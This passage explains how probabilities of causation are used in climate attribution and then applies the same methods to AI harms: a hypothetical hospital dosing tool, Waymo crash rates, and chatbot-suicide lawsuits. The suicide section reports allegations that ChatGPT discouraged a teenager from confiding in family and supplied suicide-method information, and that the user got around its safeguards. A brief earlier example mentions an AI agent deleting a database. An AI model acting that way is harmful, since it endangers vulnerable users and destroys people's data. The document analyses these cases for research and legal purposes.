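An attributable fraction describes how often something happens, and it isn't obvious that it can be used to explain what caused the hot summer of 2003. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) made the connection in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, using a theory developed by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist. The theory distinguishes a necessary cause, which is the same as a but-for cause, from a sufficient cause, which always brings the event about, though other things could also have done so.

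Hannart and colleagues illustrate the theory with two values within the 2003 study's uncertainty range. They assume that a summer that hot comes once in 125 years with human influence (p1 = 0.008) and once in 1,250 years without it (p0 = 0.0008).

| | What it measures | Formula | 2003 heatwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | The chance that the event would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred | 1 − p0/p1 | 0.9 |
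| Probability of sufficiency | The chance that the cause would have produced the event, given that neither occurred | 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) | 0.0072 |
| Probability of both | The chance that the event would happen with the cause and would not happen without it | p1 − p0 | 0.0072 |

Counting heatwaves in 10,000 hypothetical summers shows where the formulas come from. Each summer is played out twice with the same chance weather, once with human influence and once without. Heatwaves occur in 80 summers with human influence and 8 without it. If human influence never prevents a heatwave, those 8 are among the 80, and the other 72 happened only because of human influence. The probability that it was necessary for a given heatwave is therefore 72/80, or 0.9. Of the 9,992 summers that had no heatwave without human influence, the same 72 would have had one with it, so the probability that it was sufficient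 is 72/9,992, or 0.0072. On these figures, human influence was very likely necessary for the heatwave but far from sufficient. This is typical of rare events, because they also require unusual chance weather.

The probability of necessity has the same formula as the attributable fraction, but the two are equal only under two assumptions.

*Exogeneity* means that the suspected cause is not driven by other things that affect the event. A falling barometer does not meet this condition as a cause of rain, because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. Pushing the needle down by hand does nothing to the weather. But rain is much more likely after the needle drops, so anyone who took p1 and p0 from weather records would get a high probability of necessity for the barometer. Climate scientists avoid this problem by setting the greenhouse gases in the model themselves.

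*Monotonicity* means that the cause never prevents the event. Hannart and colleagues think this is realistic for many kinds of weather, since it is hard to see how greenhouse gases would prevent a heatwave. If monotonicity fails but exogeneity holds, the formula gives a lower bound on the probability of necessity. For example, if human influence prevented 3 of the 8 natural heatwaves, only 5 of the 80 would have happened anyway, and the probability of necessity would rise from 0.9 to 75/80, or about 0.94.

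Which probability matters depends on who is asking. Hannart and colleagues imagine someone who fires a gun in a seemingly deserted place and hits a person a kilometre away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury but far from sufficient, because such a shot would nearly always miss. A judge assessing the injury cares about necessity, while a planner deciding what to do about future harm often cares more about sufficiency, for instance whether continued emissions will reliably bring more heatwaves.

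The answer also depends a lot on how one describes the event. Hannart and colleagues recalculate the example for "at least one such heatwave in 200 years" instead of "a heatwave in 2003". The probability of the event is about 0.8 with human influence and 0.15 without it, so necessity and sufficiency are both around 0.8. The figure for sufficiency is certainly too high, because the calculation treats the climate of 2003 as if it had lasted for all 200 years. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, suggest choosing the threshold that maximizes the probability that human influence was both necessary and sufficient. They get 0.95 for the warming of the twentieth century, but only 0.35 for a heatwave in Argentina in December 2013, even after lowering the threshold so far that the event is barely a heatwave.

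The distinction between necessary and sufficient causes also answers a common argument that single events can't be attributed to anything. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth argued in 2012 that every weather event has several causes, so nobody can say that emissions, or any other factor, caused it. Hannart and colleagues reply that this standard is far too strict, because it counts a factor as a cause only if it is both necessary and sufficient. By that standard, none of the three failures in the hospital case caused the overdose. Hannart and colleagues also think other climate scientists are often too timid in saying only that emissions raised the probability of events like this one. Under the two assumptions, a probability of necessity of 0.9 justifies saying that emissions were very likely a necessary cause of this event.

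### The steps of an attribution study

World Weather Attribution, a group of scientists founded in 2015, publishes studies within days or weeks of a disaster. Its standard method has been peer-reviewed, but it usually publishes individual studies before a journal has reviewed them. *Attribution of Extreme Events to Climate Change* (Otto, 2023), by a co-founder of the group, divides an attribution study into ten steps, from deciding whether to do one to explaining the result to the public, with most of the scientific choices in the middle steps.

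**Event definition.** The scientists choose a variable, an area and a length of time, preferably ones that match the damage. They could define a drought as a lack of rain, dry soil or low rivers. Tandon describes one study that used rainfall for the 2019–2021 drought in Madagascar, and another that looked at the effect on soil moisture in the 2022 drought in South America, where crops had failed. Scientists can be tempted to draw the boundaries around exactly the place and days with the most extreme weather, which makes the event look rarer than it was.

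**Observed trend.** Next they fit a statistical curve for extremes to the weather records and let it shift with global temperature. The curve gives a return period, the average wait between events at least as severe. The UK passed 40°C for the first time on 19 July 2022, and the group estimated that a day that hot would occur there about once in 1,000 years even in today's climate. A trend in the records doesn't show what caused it, because local changes also affect temperature, such as cities growing around weather stations and irrigation cooling the air.

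**Model checks.** Climate models can separate these influences, but only if they reproduce the relevant weather. The scientists compare each model with the records, including the seasonal cycle and the spread of extremes, and drop those that match poorly. If no model passes, they may abandon the study. Otherwise, they use the remaining models to estimate p1, p0 and how much more intense the event became.

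In the synthesis step, scientists combine the estimates from records and models into one result with a range around it. In the British case, the records implied that an equally rare heatwave would have been about 4°C cooler without global warming, while the models implied about 2°C. The group concluded that climate change had made the heat at least ten times more likely, and called this estimate conservative. Otto argues that synthesis needs expert judgment as well as statistics. For the 2022 drought in western Europe, the scientists judged from all their evidence that climate change had made the dryness of the deeper soil three to four times more likely, though a purely statistical combination would not have given a significant result. Such judgment uses physical knowledge that the statistics leave out, but it also makes it easier for scientists to reach the answer they expected. That is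 a good reason to publish the separate estimates next to the combined one.

**Vulnerability and exposure.** Finally, the scientists ask why the weather did so much damage. In Madagascar, they found that poverty, poor infrastructure and dependence on rain-fed farming were the main causes of the food crisis, and that climate change had played "no more than a small part". Without this step, a study can make the climate look responsible for a disaster that mostly had other causes. Jézéquel, Bastos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Broadening the scope of anthropogenic influence in extreme event attribution* that local politicians have used climate change in this way to avoid blame.

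Jézéquel and colleagues knew of only one study of a single weather event that had measured human influence on both the hazard and part of the exposure and vulnerability. In that study, Antonia Sebastian and colleagues modelled the peak flow of floodwater in Houston during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, with and without climate change and with and without the city's growth. Urban growth alone raised the peak by 54%, climate change alone by 20%, and the two together by 84%, which is ten points more than the sum of the separate effects. Effects that multiply would produce about the same gap, since 1.54 × 1.20 is about 1.85, but the uncertainty on the combined figure (±35 points) is much larger than the gap. The model doesn't determine which cause should get the extra ten points.

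### The 2010 Russian heatwave

Western Russia had an exceptional heatwave in July 2010, and two groups of scientists seemed to reach opposite conclusions about its cause. Randall Dole and colleagues (2011) found that it was mainly natural. A persistent area of high pressure had blocked cooler air, and such blocks occur without any contribution from greenhouse gases. Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou (2011) calculated a roughly 80% chance that Moscow's July temperature record would not have occurred without the recent warming.

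Friederike Otto and colleagues (2012) showed that both groups could be right because they had asked different questions. Dole's group had asked how much of the heatwave's magnitude came from warming, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked about its probability. Using a very large set of simulations, Otto and colleagues found that warming explained only a small part of the heat, but that heatwaves of this size had become about three times as frequent between the 1960s and the 2000s.

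The same hot month can be mostly natural in its magnitude and mostly due to warming in its probability. Suppose July temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, warming has moved the whole curve up by 1°C, and one July is 5°C above the old average. Warming supplied one of the five degrees, or 20% of the magnitude. Before the warming, a July at least that hot was 2.5 standard deviations above average and had a probability of about 0.6%. Afterwards, it is only 2 standard deviations above the new average and has a probability of about 2.3%. The risk ratio is therefore 3.7, and the attributable fraction is 0.73.

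Confusing a change in an event's probability with a share of its damage can lead to large errors. Some researchers have multiplied the total damage from an event by its attributable fraction, and Tandon describes two examples. For Hurricane Harvey, multiplying about $90 billion in damage by a fraction of about three-quarters led to the conclusion that climate change was responsible for $67 billion. For the Russian heatwave, multiplying more than 55,000 deaths by an 80% chance that the heatwave would not have occurred without warming led to almost 45,000 deaths being attributed to human-caused climate change.

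Critics replied that this inflates the figure because it assumes that weather just below the threshold does no harm. In the invented example, July would have been 4°C above average without warming, instead of 5°C, and would still have killed many people. Some of the researchers who made the Harvey estimate later published their own warning that the attributable fraction describes a class of events and generally doesn't measure how much of a particular event's impact humans caused.

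A better method is to estimate the harm itself with and without the cause. Dann Mitchell and colleagues did this for London in summer 2003 by combining simulated temperatures with the city's known relationship between heat and deaths. They attributed 64 of an estimated 315 heat deaths, about a fifth, to climate change. A similar study of Switzerland in summer 2022 attributed 60% of 623 heat-related deaths to climate change. This method requires a good estimate of how the harm grows with the severity of the event, which for most kinds of damage is harder to get than p1 and p0.

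### Holding the circumstances fixed

Some climate scientists prefer not to estimate the probability of the event. In the storyline approach, they take the weather pattern as given and ask how warming changed its effects. They may force a climate model to follow the observed winds day by day, then repeat the run with the background warming removed. A study of Hurricane Dorian (2019) simulated the storm's landfall over today's sea and over the cooler pre-industrial sea, and estimated that climate change increased its heaviest three-hour rainfall by 8–18%.

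The probability approach lets the weather vary freely. Otto cites a study that found climate change made Siberia's long hot spell in 2020 at least 600 times more likely. It also found that an equally rare event would have been two degrees cooler without climate change. This second result compares equally rare events in two climates, whereas a storyline study would compare the same weather pattern in both.

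Lawyers and accident investigators would probably find storylines more familiar. Lloyd and Shepherd (2021), in *Climate change attribution and legal contexts*, compare them to case studies and argue that reasoning from general knowledge to a particular case is sound science. They were defending testimony by Trenberth for a group of young people who had sued the US government. The government's expert objected that existing models could not separate regional climate change from local influences such as forest management, and so could not link it to any one person's losses. Lloyd and Shepherd answer that local conditions are part of how warming causes damage, not a competing explanation: "There can be no frost heave in a road without a road." They add that requiring models to reach the individual harm would rule out nearly every published attribution study. Their argument seems right about whether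 warming contributed, but it helps less with how much, because the damage to a road also depends on how well it was built.

Because a storyline study holds the weather pattern fixed, its result excludes any effect of warming on the pattern itself. If warming made a type of storm 10% wetter but half as common, a storyline study of one storm would show only the extra rain. Scientists using the probability approach may miss a real effect where records are short, because the uncertainty is large, and poor countries tend to have the shortest records. Otto reports that some critics consider the probability approach unethical for this reason and would replace it with storylines. She thinks they underrate its flexibility, and that the two approaches mostly differ in how much they hold fixed. Many studies now combine them, for instance by measuring both how often a given weather pattern occurs and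 how much hotter or wetter it has become.

### Tracing damage to particular companies

An estimate of human influence as a whole doesn't answer Allen's question, because a lawsuit needs a particular defendant. Tracing harm to particular emitters is a further step, called source attribution. Lloyd and Shepherd saw no fundamental obstacle to it, since scientists can run a climate model with and without one company's emissions. Two papers in *Nature* did something like this in 2025 for the "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement.

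Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin estimated how much income was lost to extreme heat because of a single company's emissions. They simulated global temperature with all historical emissions, then again without one company's emissions, which included those from customers burning its products. They translated the temperature difference into changes in the hottest days of the year in each region, and used past economic data to estimate how much income those changes had cost. For Chevron, the investor-owned company with the highest emissions in their data, they estimated the losses from extreme heat between 1991 and 2020 at $791 billion to $3.6 trillion.

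Yann Quilcaille and colleagues analysed 213 heatwaves reported between 2000 and 2023 and the emissions of 180 carbon majors, which are large fossil fuel and cement producers. They did not estimate the damage the heatwaves caused. Climate change made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in 2000–2009 and about 200 times more likely in 2010–2019. About a quarter of the heatwaves would have been virtually impossible without it. The carbon majors together accounted for roughly half of the increase in intensity. Depending on the company, one carbon major's emissions alone were enough to make possible between 16 and 53 heatwaves that would have been virtually impossible in a pre-industrial climate.

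These company-level figures can't be summed to a valid total, because the counts for different companies overlap. Many companies can each have emitted enough to make the same heatwave possible, which is overdetermination on a very large scale. Callahan and Mankin count a tonne of carbon dioxide against the company that produced the fuel, but one could also count it against the power station that burned the fuel or the household that used the electricity.

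The choice of baseline is harder to defend. Removing Chevron's emissions from the simulation assumes that the oil would have stayed in the ground and that nobody else would have sold more to Chevron's customers, but other producers would surely have replaced some of it. One can argue that a company should answer for what it did, whatever its rivals would have done in its place, and the law often takes that view of pre-emption. That is a question of responsibility, which climate modelling can't resolve. The economic link is also much less certain than the physics, which helps explain why the highest estimate for Chevron is more than four times the lowest.

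### Doubts about single events

Pielke, in *Is Single Extreme Event Attribution Even Possible?*, argues that attributing single events is a mistake. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance can produce completely different weather within a couple of weeks. A world without emissions would have had a different storm, or none, in place of 2019's Hurricane Dorian. Simulating the same storm over a cooler sea therefore shows only how a model behaves, not what caused the real storm. Pielke compares it to asking what colour your eyes would be if your mother had married a different man.

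Pielke's argument relies on describing the event down to the exact state of the atmosphere. On that description, every human activity that disturbs the air is a but-for cause of every later storm, which he more or less accepts. Too many things then count as causes, as with the poisoned man's dinner. Stott and his co-authors avoided this by describing the event more broadly, as any summer more than 1.6°C above average, which a different atmosphere could also produce. The objection is more serious for storyline studies. The Dorian study is best understood as measuring how much a storm of that kind depends on sea temperature.

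Pielke also objects that climate change is by definition a change in the statistics of the weather, so it can no more cause a storm than a rise in a baseball player's batting average can cause a home run. This is correct as a point about definitions. But in their simulations, scientists remove the human influence on the climate, mainly greenhouse gases, which trap heat regardless of the statistics. In the baseball comparison, those gases are more like whatever changed the batter's swing.

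Pielke wrote while a committee of the US National Academies was reviewing the field. Its report, *Attribution of Extreme Weather and Climate Events and Their Impacts*, came out in July 2026 and treats climate change's contribution to a specific event as something scientists can assess. Inside Climate News' *As Climate Extremes Collide, Attribution Science Evolves* quotes the committee's chair, James Hurrell, as saying that human influence is now clear in extreme heat, heavy rain, and combined heat and drought. Confidence is lower for small, violent events such as hailstorms.

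Even for heat, the figures can depend on assumptions that are hard to check. *美NASEM发布报告称“极端事件归因”科学领域快速发展* (文, 2026), a Chinese news article about the committee's report, mentions a comparison of studies of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. By some methods it was a once-in-1,000-years event, while by others a similar heatwave would occur about every 50 years.

A claim that an event was "virtually impossible" without climate change depends partly on the shape that scientists assume for the tail of the probability curve, where there are few or no observations. Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019), in *Climate Extreme Event Attribution Using Multivariate Peaks-over-Thresholds Modeling and Counterfactual Theory*, compare two shapes. A bell curve falls so steeply that a small shift makes the worst events almost impossible in the cooler world, and the probability of necessity approaches 1 as the event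 gets more extreme. With a heavier tail, extreme events are rare but possible in both worlds, and the probability of necessity levels off below 1 (at around 0.7, in their example).

Attribution also depends on how strongly extremes in different places are linked. Kiriliouk and Naveau consider two sites that each exceed a certain level once in 100 years. The average of the two sites exceeds that level once in 100 years if they always move together, and once in 979 years if they are independent. Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the Importance of Tail Assumptions in Climate Extreme Event Attribution*, tested three ways of modelling this link on simulated data and on rainfall from climate models. They found that an accurate model of the link mattered more than an accurate model of each place's distribution, and that one widely used method tended to exaggerate the human contribution.

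Machine learning adds another source of disagreement. Some researchers now train a model to predict extreme events from past conditions, then feed it the conditions of a cooler world. Chou, Zeger and Huynh (2025), in *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution*, tested this approach on 17,910 days of Californian wildfires from 2003 to 2020. On 380 of those days a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. They trained five kinds of model, all about equally good at predicting such days. On 42% of the extreme days, the models gave conflicting results about whether climate change had made the fire's growth more or less likely. When results were pooled over all the days, every model showed an increase in likelihood, with risk ratios between 1.22 and 1.40.

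The usual tests of a model would not have shown which model to trust. In simulations where Chou and colleagues knew the true answer, standard scores for predictive accuracy were only weakly to moderately related to the error in the attribution. Calibration, meaning how closely the predicted probabilities match how often events really happen, was a much better guide, except when the comparison climate was very different from the climate in the training data. Chou and colleagues recommend estimating the effect over many events and reporting the results of several models. Otherwise, each side in a lawsuit over a single fire could find a respectable model that supports its case.

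## Estimating how much the AI system raised the probability of harm

The attributable fraction for the hospital's dosing tool depends on how the investigator defines the harm, the AI system, and the absence of that system. Different definitions can give fractions anywhere from 0.50 to 0.92 for the same overdose, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Climate scientists seldom argue about what to remove from the baseline because they are nearly always asking about human emissions.

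### Choosing the harm, the system and the baseline

Describing the harm narrowly tends to raise the attributable fraction. On short-staffed nights, the hospital had 12 serious overdoses per 100,000 orders with the tool and 3 without it. Suppose 9 of the 12 were tenfold errors but only 1 of the 3 was, because doctors who type in doses by hand mostly make other mistakes. The fraction is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75 for "a serious overdose" and 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 for "a tenfold overdose".

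Hannart and Naveau describe the same effect for global warming. Without emissions, some upward trend in temperature could quite easily have happened, but one as steep as the observed trend would have been nearly impossible. In the hospital case, the broader description seems fairer, since an eightfold overdose would have hurt the patient about as badly. In any case, the investigator should choose a description before she sees the rates.

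She also has to decide whether "the AI system" means only the model or also the software around it, its safeguards and its settings. The hospital's figures all come from orders placed while the dose alarm was off. But if the update that silenced the alarm was part of installing the tool, a hospital without the tool would have had a working alarm. If that alarm had stopped two of the three overdoses that happen without the tool, p0 would be 1 instead of 3, and the fraction would rise to 1 − 1/12 = 0.92.

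Driverless taxis raise a similar problem because they can get help from remote staff. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems, found that two US companies record the driver differently in federal crash reports. Waymo enters "none", while Cruise always entered a remote operator. Counting only the "none" reports as driverless gives 456 crashes for 2021–2024, all but one of them Waymo's.

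The last choice is the baseline. In the hospital, "no AI" and "a human doing the task" are the same baseline, because without the tool a doctor would have had to choose the dose. The two differ for chatbots, since many of the conversations people have with them late at night would otherwise not have taken place with anyone. A third possible baseline is a better-designed AI, such as the same tool with a cap that blocks doses far above the normal range. We assume that a capped tool would lead to 6 overdoses per 100,000 orders on short-staffed nights.

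### The hospital's figures

| Comparison | Attributable fraction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool or no tool, short-staffed night | 1 − 3/12 = 0.75 | How far did having the tool account for overdoses on nights like this one? |
| Tool or no tool, fully staffed night | 1 − 2/4 = 0.50 | The same, for a patient harmed on an ordinary night |
| Tool or no tool, all nights | 1 − 2.2/5.6 = 0.61 | What share of its overdoses would the hospital avoid by withdrawing the tool? |
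| Tool or capped tool, short-staffed night | 1 − 6/12 = 0.50 | How much did leaving out the cap matter? |

The figure for all nights assumes that a fifth of them are short-staffed and that every night has the same number of orders. The average rate is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 with the tool and 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 without it, which gives (5.6 − 2.2) / 5.6 = 0.61. A manager deciding whether to keep the tool needs this figure, but it is the wrong one for this patient because the investigator knows that the night was short-staffed. She should generally use whatever she knows about the circumstances before the harm, such as the ward and the drug, though each added detail leaves her with fewer comparable orders.

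There may be too few overdoses to estimate the attributable fraction precisely. If the short-staffed rates came from exactly 100,000 orders with the tool and 100,000 without it, they would be based on 12 overdoses with the tool and 3 without it. The 95% confidence interval for the attributable fraction would then run from about 0.07 to 0.96. With ten times as many orders and the same rates, it would narrow to roughly 0.6 to 0.85.

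The cap matters to a dispute between the hospital and the developer. If the tool, with or without the cap, never prevents an overdose and the cap never causes one, then of every 12 overdoses with the uncapped tool, 3 would have happened with no tool, 3 more would have happened with a capped tool, and 6 happened only because the tool had no cap. A complaint that the developer left out the cap concerns those 6, while a complaint that the hospital should never have bought the tool concerns all 9 that would not have happened without it.

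Attributable fractions for different causes can sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of the harm. With the tool in place, short staffing has an attributable fraction of 1 − 4/12 = 0.67, which added to the tool's 0.75 gives 1.42.

### If the tool also prevents overdoses

The investigator can read 0.75 as the probability of necessity only by assuming that the tool never prevents an overdose. A similar assumption was plausible for greenhouse gases and heatwaves, but this one is hard to believe because hospitals buy dosing tools partly to avoid doctors' mistakes.

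Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what remains without it. They still assume exogeneity, which here means that the orders with and without the tool are otherwise alike. The probability of necessity then lies between two bounds:

- lower bound = (p1 − p0)/p1, or 0 if p0 is larger than p1
- upper bound = (1 − p0)/p1, or 1 if that is smaller

For the short-staffed night the bounds are 0.75 and 1. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow them without further data or assumptions. The reason is that the rates reveal only the net effect of the tool, 9 extra overdoses, which several combinations of harm and prevention could produce:

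| Orders that would go wrong either way | Overdoses the tool causes | Overdoses the tool prevents | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 1 | 11 | 2 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| 0 | 12 | 3 | 12/12 = 1 |

The most accurate row depends on whether the tool and the doctors make mistakes on the same orders. If both confuse drugs with similar names, the overlap could be large. But if the tool misreads units while doctors make mistakes when tired, they will hardly ever get the same order wrong among the 100,000, and the last row is about right. So 0.75 looks too low for the overdose in question, where the tool proposed the tenfold dose. The investigator could hide the case in an ordinary batch, as with the pharmacist's order, and count how many doctors order an overdose without the tool.

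For common harms, the upper bound can also be informative. If a screening tool wrongly rejects 90% of a group of applicants and human recruiters would wrongly reject 60%, the probability that the tool caused a given wrongful rejection is between 0.33 and 0.44.

### If users choose when to rely on the tool

Doctors may use the tool mainly for difficult orders. If so, that difficulty would account for some of the extra overdoses, and simply comparing overdose rates would exaggerate the tool's effect. For this reason, Tian and Pearl call "attributable fraction" a misnomer. The formula compares two frequencies, and the result is an attribution only under causal assumptions.

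A randomised trial removes this bias, but an estimate from it can still be wrong for a particular victim. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 without it, so the attributable fraction is only 0.125. Outside the trial, patients choose whether to take the drug, and half do. Of every 1,000 who take it, 2 die, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who don't.

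The manufacturer wants the court to look only at the trial, but combining the trial with data on 2,000 patients outside it shows that the drug was necessary for both deaths among the 1,000 who took it. The trial's death rate without the drug implies that 28 of the 2,000 would have died if none had taken it. All 28 of those deaths occurred among the 1,000 who avoided the drug, so nobody who took it would have died without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, not the 0.125 estimated from the trial alone. The patients who would have died without the drug had all chosen not to take it, which the trial could not show because it assigned treatment.

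Tian and Pearl contrived these numbers, and real data would rarely give such a clean result. Still, an AI developer with both a trial and ordinary usage records could combine them in the same way if both describe the same kind of user. The example also suggests that a small trial effect should be treated cautiously as a defence, since the people who chose to rely on the system may differ from the average participant.

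### Harm that would have come later anyway

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins raised a different objection in 1988. The attributable fraction counts only the cases that would not have occurred by the end of some period without the exposure. But an exposure can also cause a case by making it occur earlier in the period than it otherwise would have. Greenland and Robins argued that the attributable fraction is therefore not the probability of causation, and that you usually can't tell from population data alone how large the difference is. In 1999 Greenland called confusing the two "a methodologic error that has become a social problem", because courts and compensation schemes relied on it.

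This is pre-emption expressed in probabilities. In the earlier example of the deleted database, the probability that the data are gone by the end of the day is 1 with or without the AI agent, so the attributable fraction is 0 even though the agent deleted them.

Counting harm in smaller units makes the AI system's contribution easier to estimate. If the hospital counted patients who suffer an overdose during their stay, the tool's error on Monday would seem to make no difference whenever a doctor would have caused an overdose on Wednesday anyway. The hospital counts orders instead, so it compares Monday's overdose only with what would have happened to Monday's order without the tool. A slow disease or a long decline in someone's mental health may have no natural smaller unit to count.

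### Driverless taxis and human drivers

The best real estimates of p1 and p0 for an AI system probably come from driverless taxis. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024.

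| Crashes per million miles | Source | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in the Waymo car | Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious enough to report to police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
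| Injury, among those crashes | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

Both comparisons take automated crashes from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and human crashes from police records. Companies have had to report even a scrape, while human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for missing reports. It also weights human crash rates towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues filtered the automated crashes instead and did not adjust the human figures. They read the descriptions of 736 automated crashes and kept the 22% that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police.

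These decisions have a large effect on p0. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculated a human rate of 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. The two studies also cover different years and draw the area's boundaries differently, and the weighting towards riskier neighbourhoods may explain much of the rest. Their conclusions (90% and 76% fewer injury crashes) are closer than their baselines, partly because Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer of Waymo's own crashes.

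Since p1 is lower than p0, the formula would give a negative attributable fraction. The bounds for any one crash are then 0 and 1, so Waymo's good overall record doesn't show whether its software caused a particular collision. Rates for separate types of crash are a little more informative. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by the automated vehicles could distort this comparison by making other drivers hit them more often, though Jang saw no sign of it in the data.

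Critics of such comparisons also point out that driverless taxis often travel empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. In Jang's comparison, 28% of the automated vehicles' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human-driven vehicles' crashes. The figure was 44% for occupied automated vehicles, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

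Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo's record can't yet show whether it has fewer of them per mile than human drivers. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving vehicles, said Waymo would need a billion miles to show this. The figures from Teoh and colleagues support him. Human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, as Waymo did. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to test fatalities separately.

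The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this average a legitimate baseline, but point out that it measures how people do drive, not how well a person could drive.

### Simulated fatal crashes

In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo tried the stricter baseline by simulating 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, replacing one driver at a time with Waymo's software. In 52 simulations the software replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39 it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it prevented 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another car struck the Waymo car from behind, as in the original crash.

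By design, the human drivers in such a study avoided none of the crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the danger. In 16 simulated conflicts, the software prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The software thus prevented 12 more crashes than the actual drivers, but only 2 more than the model driver. No human is that attentive all the time, as the researchers note, but a court might well ask what a careful driver would have done.

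For almost every crash, the 2021 study used a single reconstruction, based on police records that mostly left out other traffic. Waymo had acknowledged a year earlier, in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), that such simulations predict what could have happened but can't establish exactly what would have. The studies have a more basic limitation for attribution: they start from crashes that humans had, so, as Scanlon and colleagues recognise, they can't reveal crashes that the software would start and a human would avoid. To find those, investigators would have to reconstruct the crashes of automated cars and replace the software with an attentive human or a better system. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash did this for one component, the emergency braking.

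### Suicides after chatbot use

For deaths by suicide after chatbot use, p0 is much harder to estimate. The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed in California in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information about methods of suicide. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, but the conversations continued. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. It argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use.

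Similar suits followed. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a Canadian mother's case, and CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* says the mother's claim concerns the chatbot's design. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that a lack of safeguards allowed ChatGPT to deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide.

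The two sides are partly arguing about different baselines. When plaintiffs blame the design or the missing safeguards, they compare what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had been safer, for instance if it had ended such a conversation. When OpenAI mentions earlier suicidal thoughts, it compares what happened with the same person's life without ChatGPT. An existing illness raises p0, but p1 may still have been higher, and a bad conversation may increase risk most in someone who is already ill. Greenland and Robins's objection also applies here, since a chatbot that brought a death forward would be one of the causes of that death even if the person would have remained at high risk without it.

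The available data show how many people are exposed, but not how the exposure affects them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It did not report how many of them later harmed themselves. Even that number would need to be compared with how many would have done so without the chatbot. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year, so about 9,000 of a service's 100 million ordinary users would die by suicide each year even if the service had no effect. Even a long list of users who died therefore can't establish whether a chatbot raised the risk.

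Studies of chatbots' effects don't establish how much chatbots raise the probability of harm. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to use as well as the reverse, and the study had no group without a chatbot. Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports, but they make it risky to assume that chatbots never prevent a suicide.

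When neither probability is known, the probability of necessity could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the statistics are almost no help in judging an individual case. The transcript, the person's messages to others and their medical history are probably better evidence.

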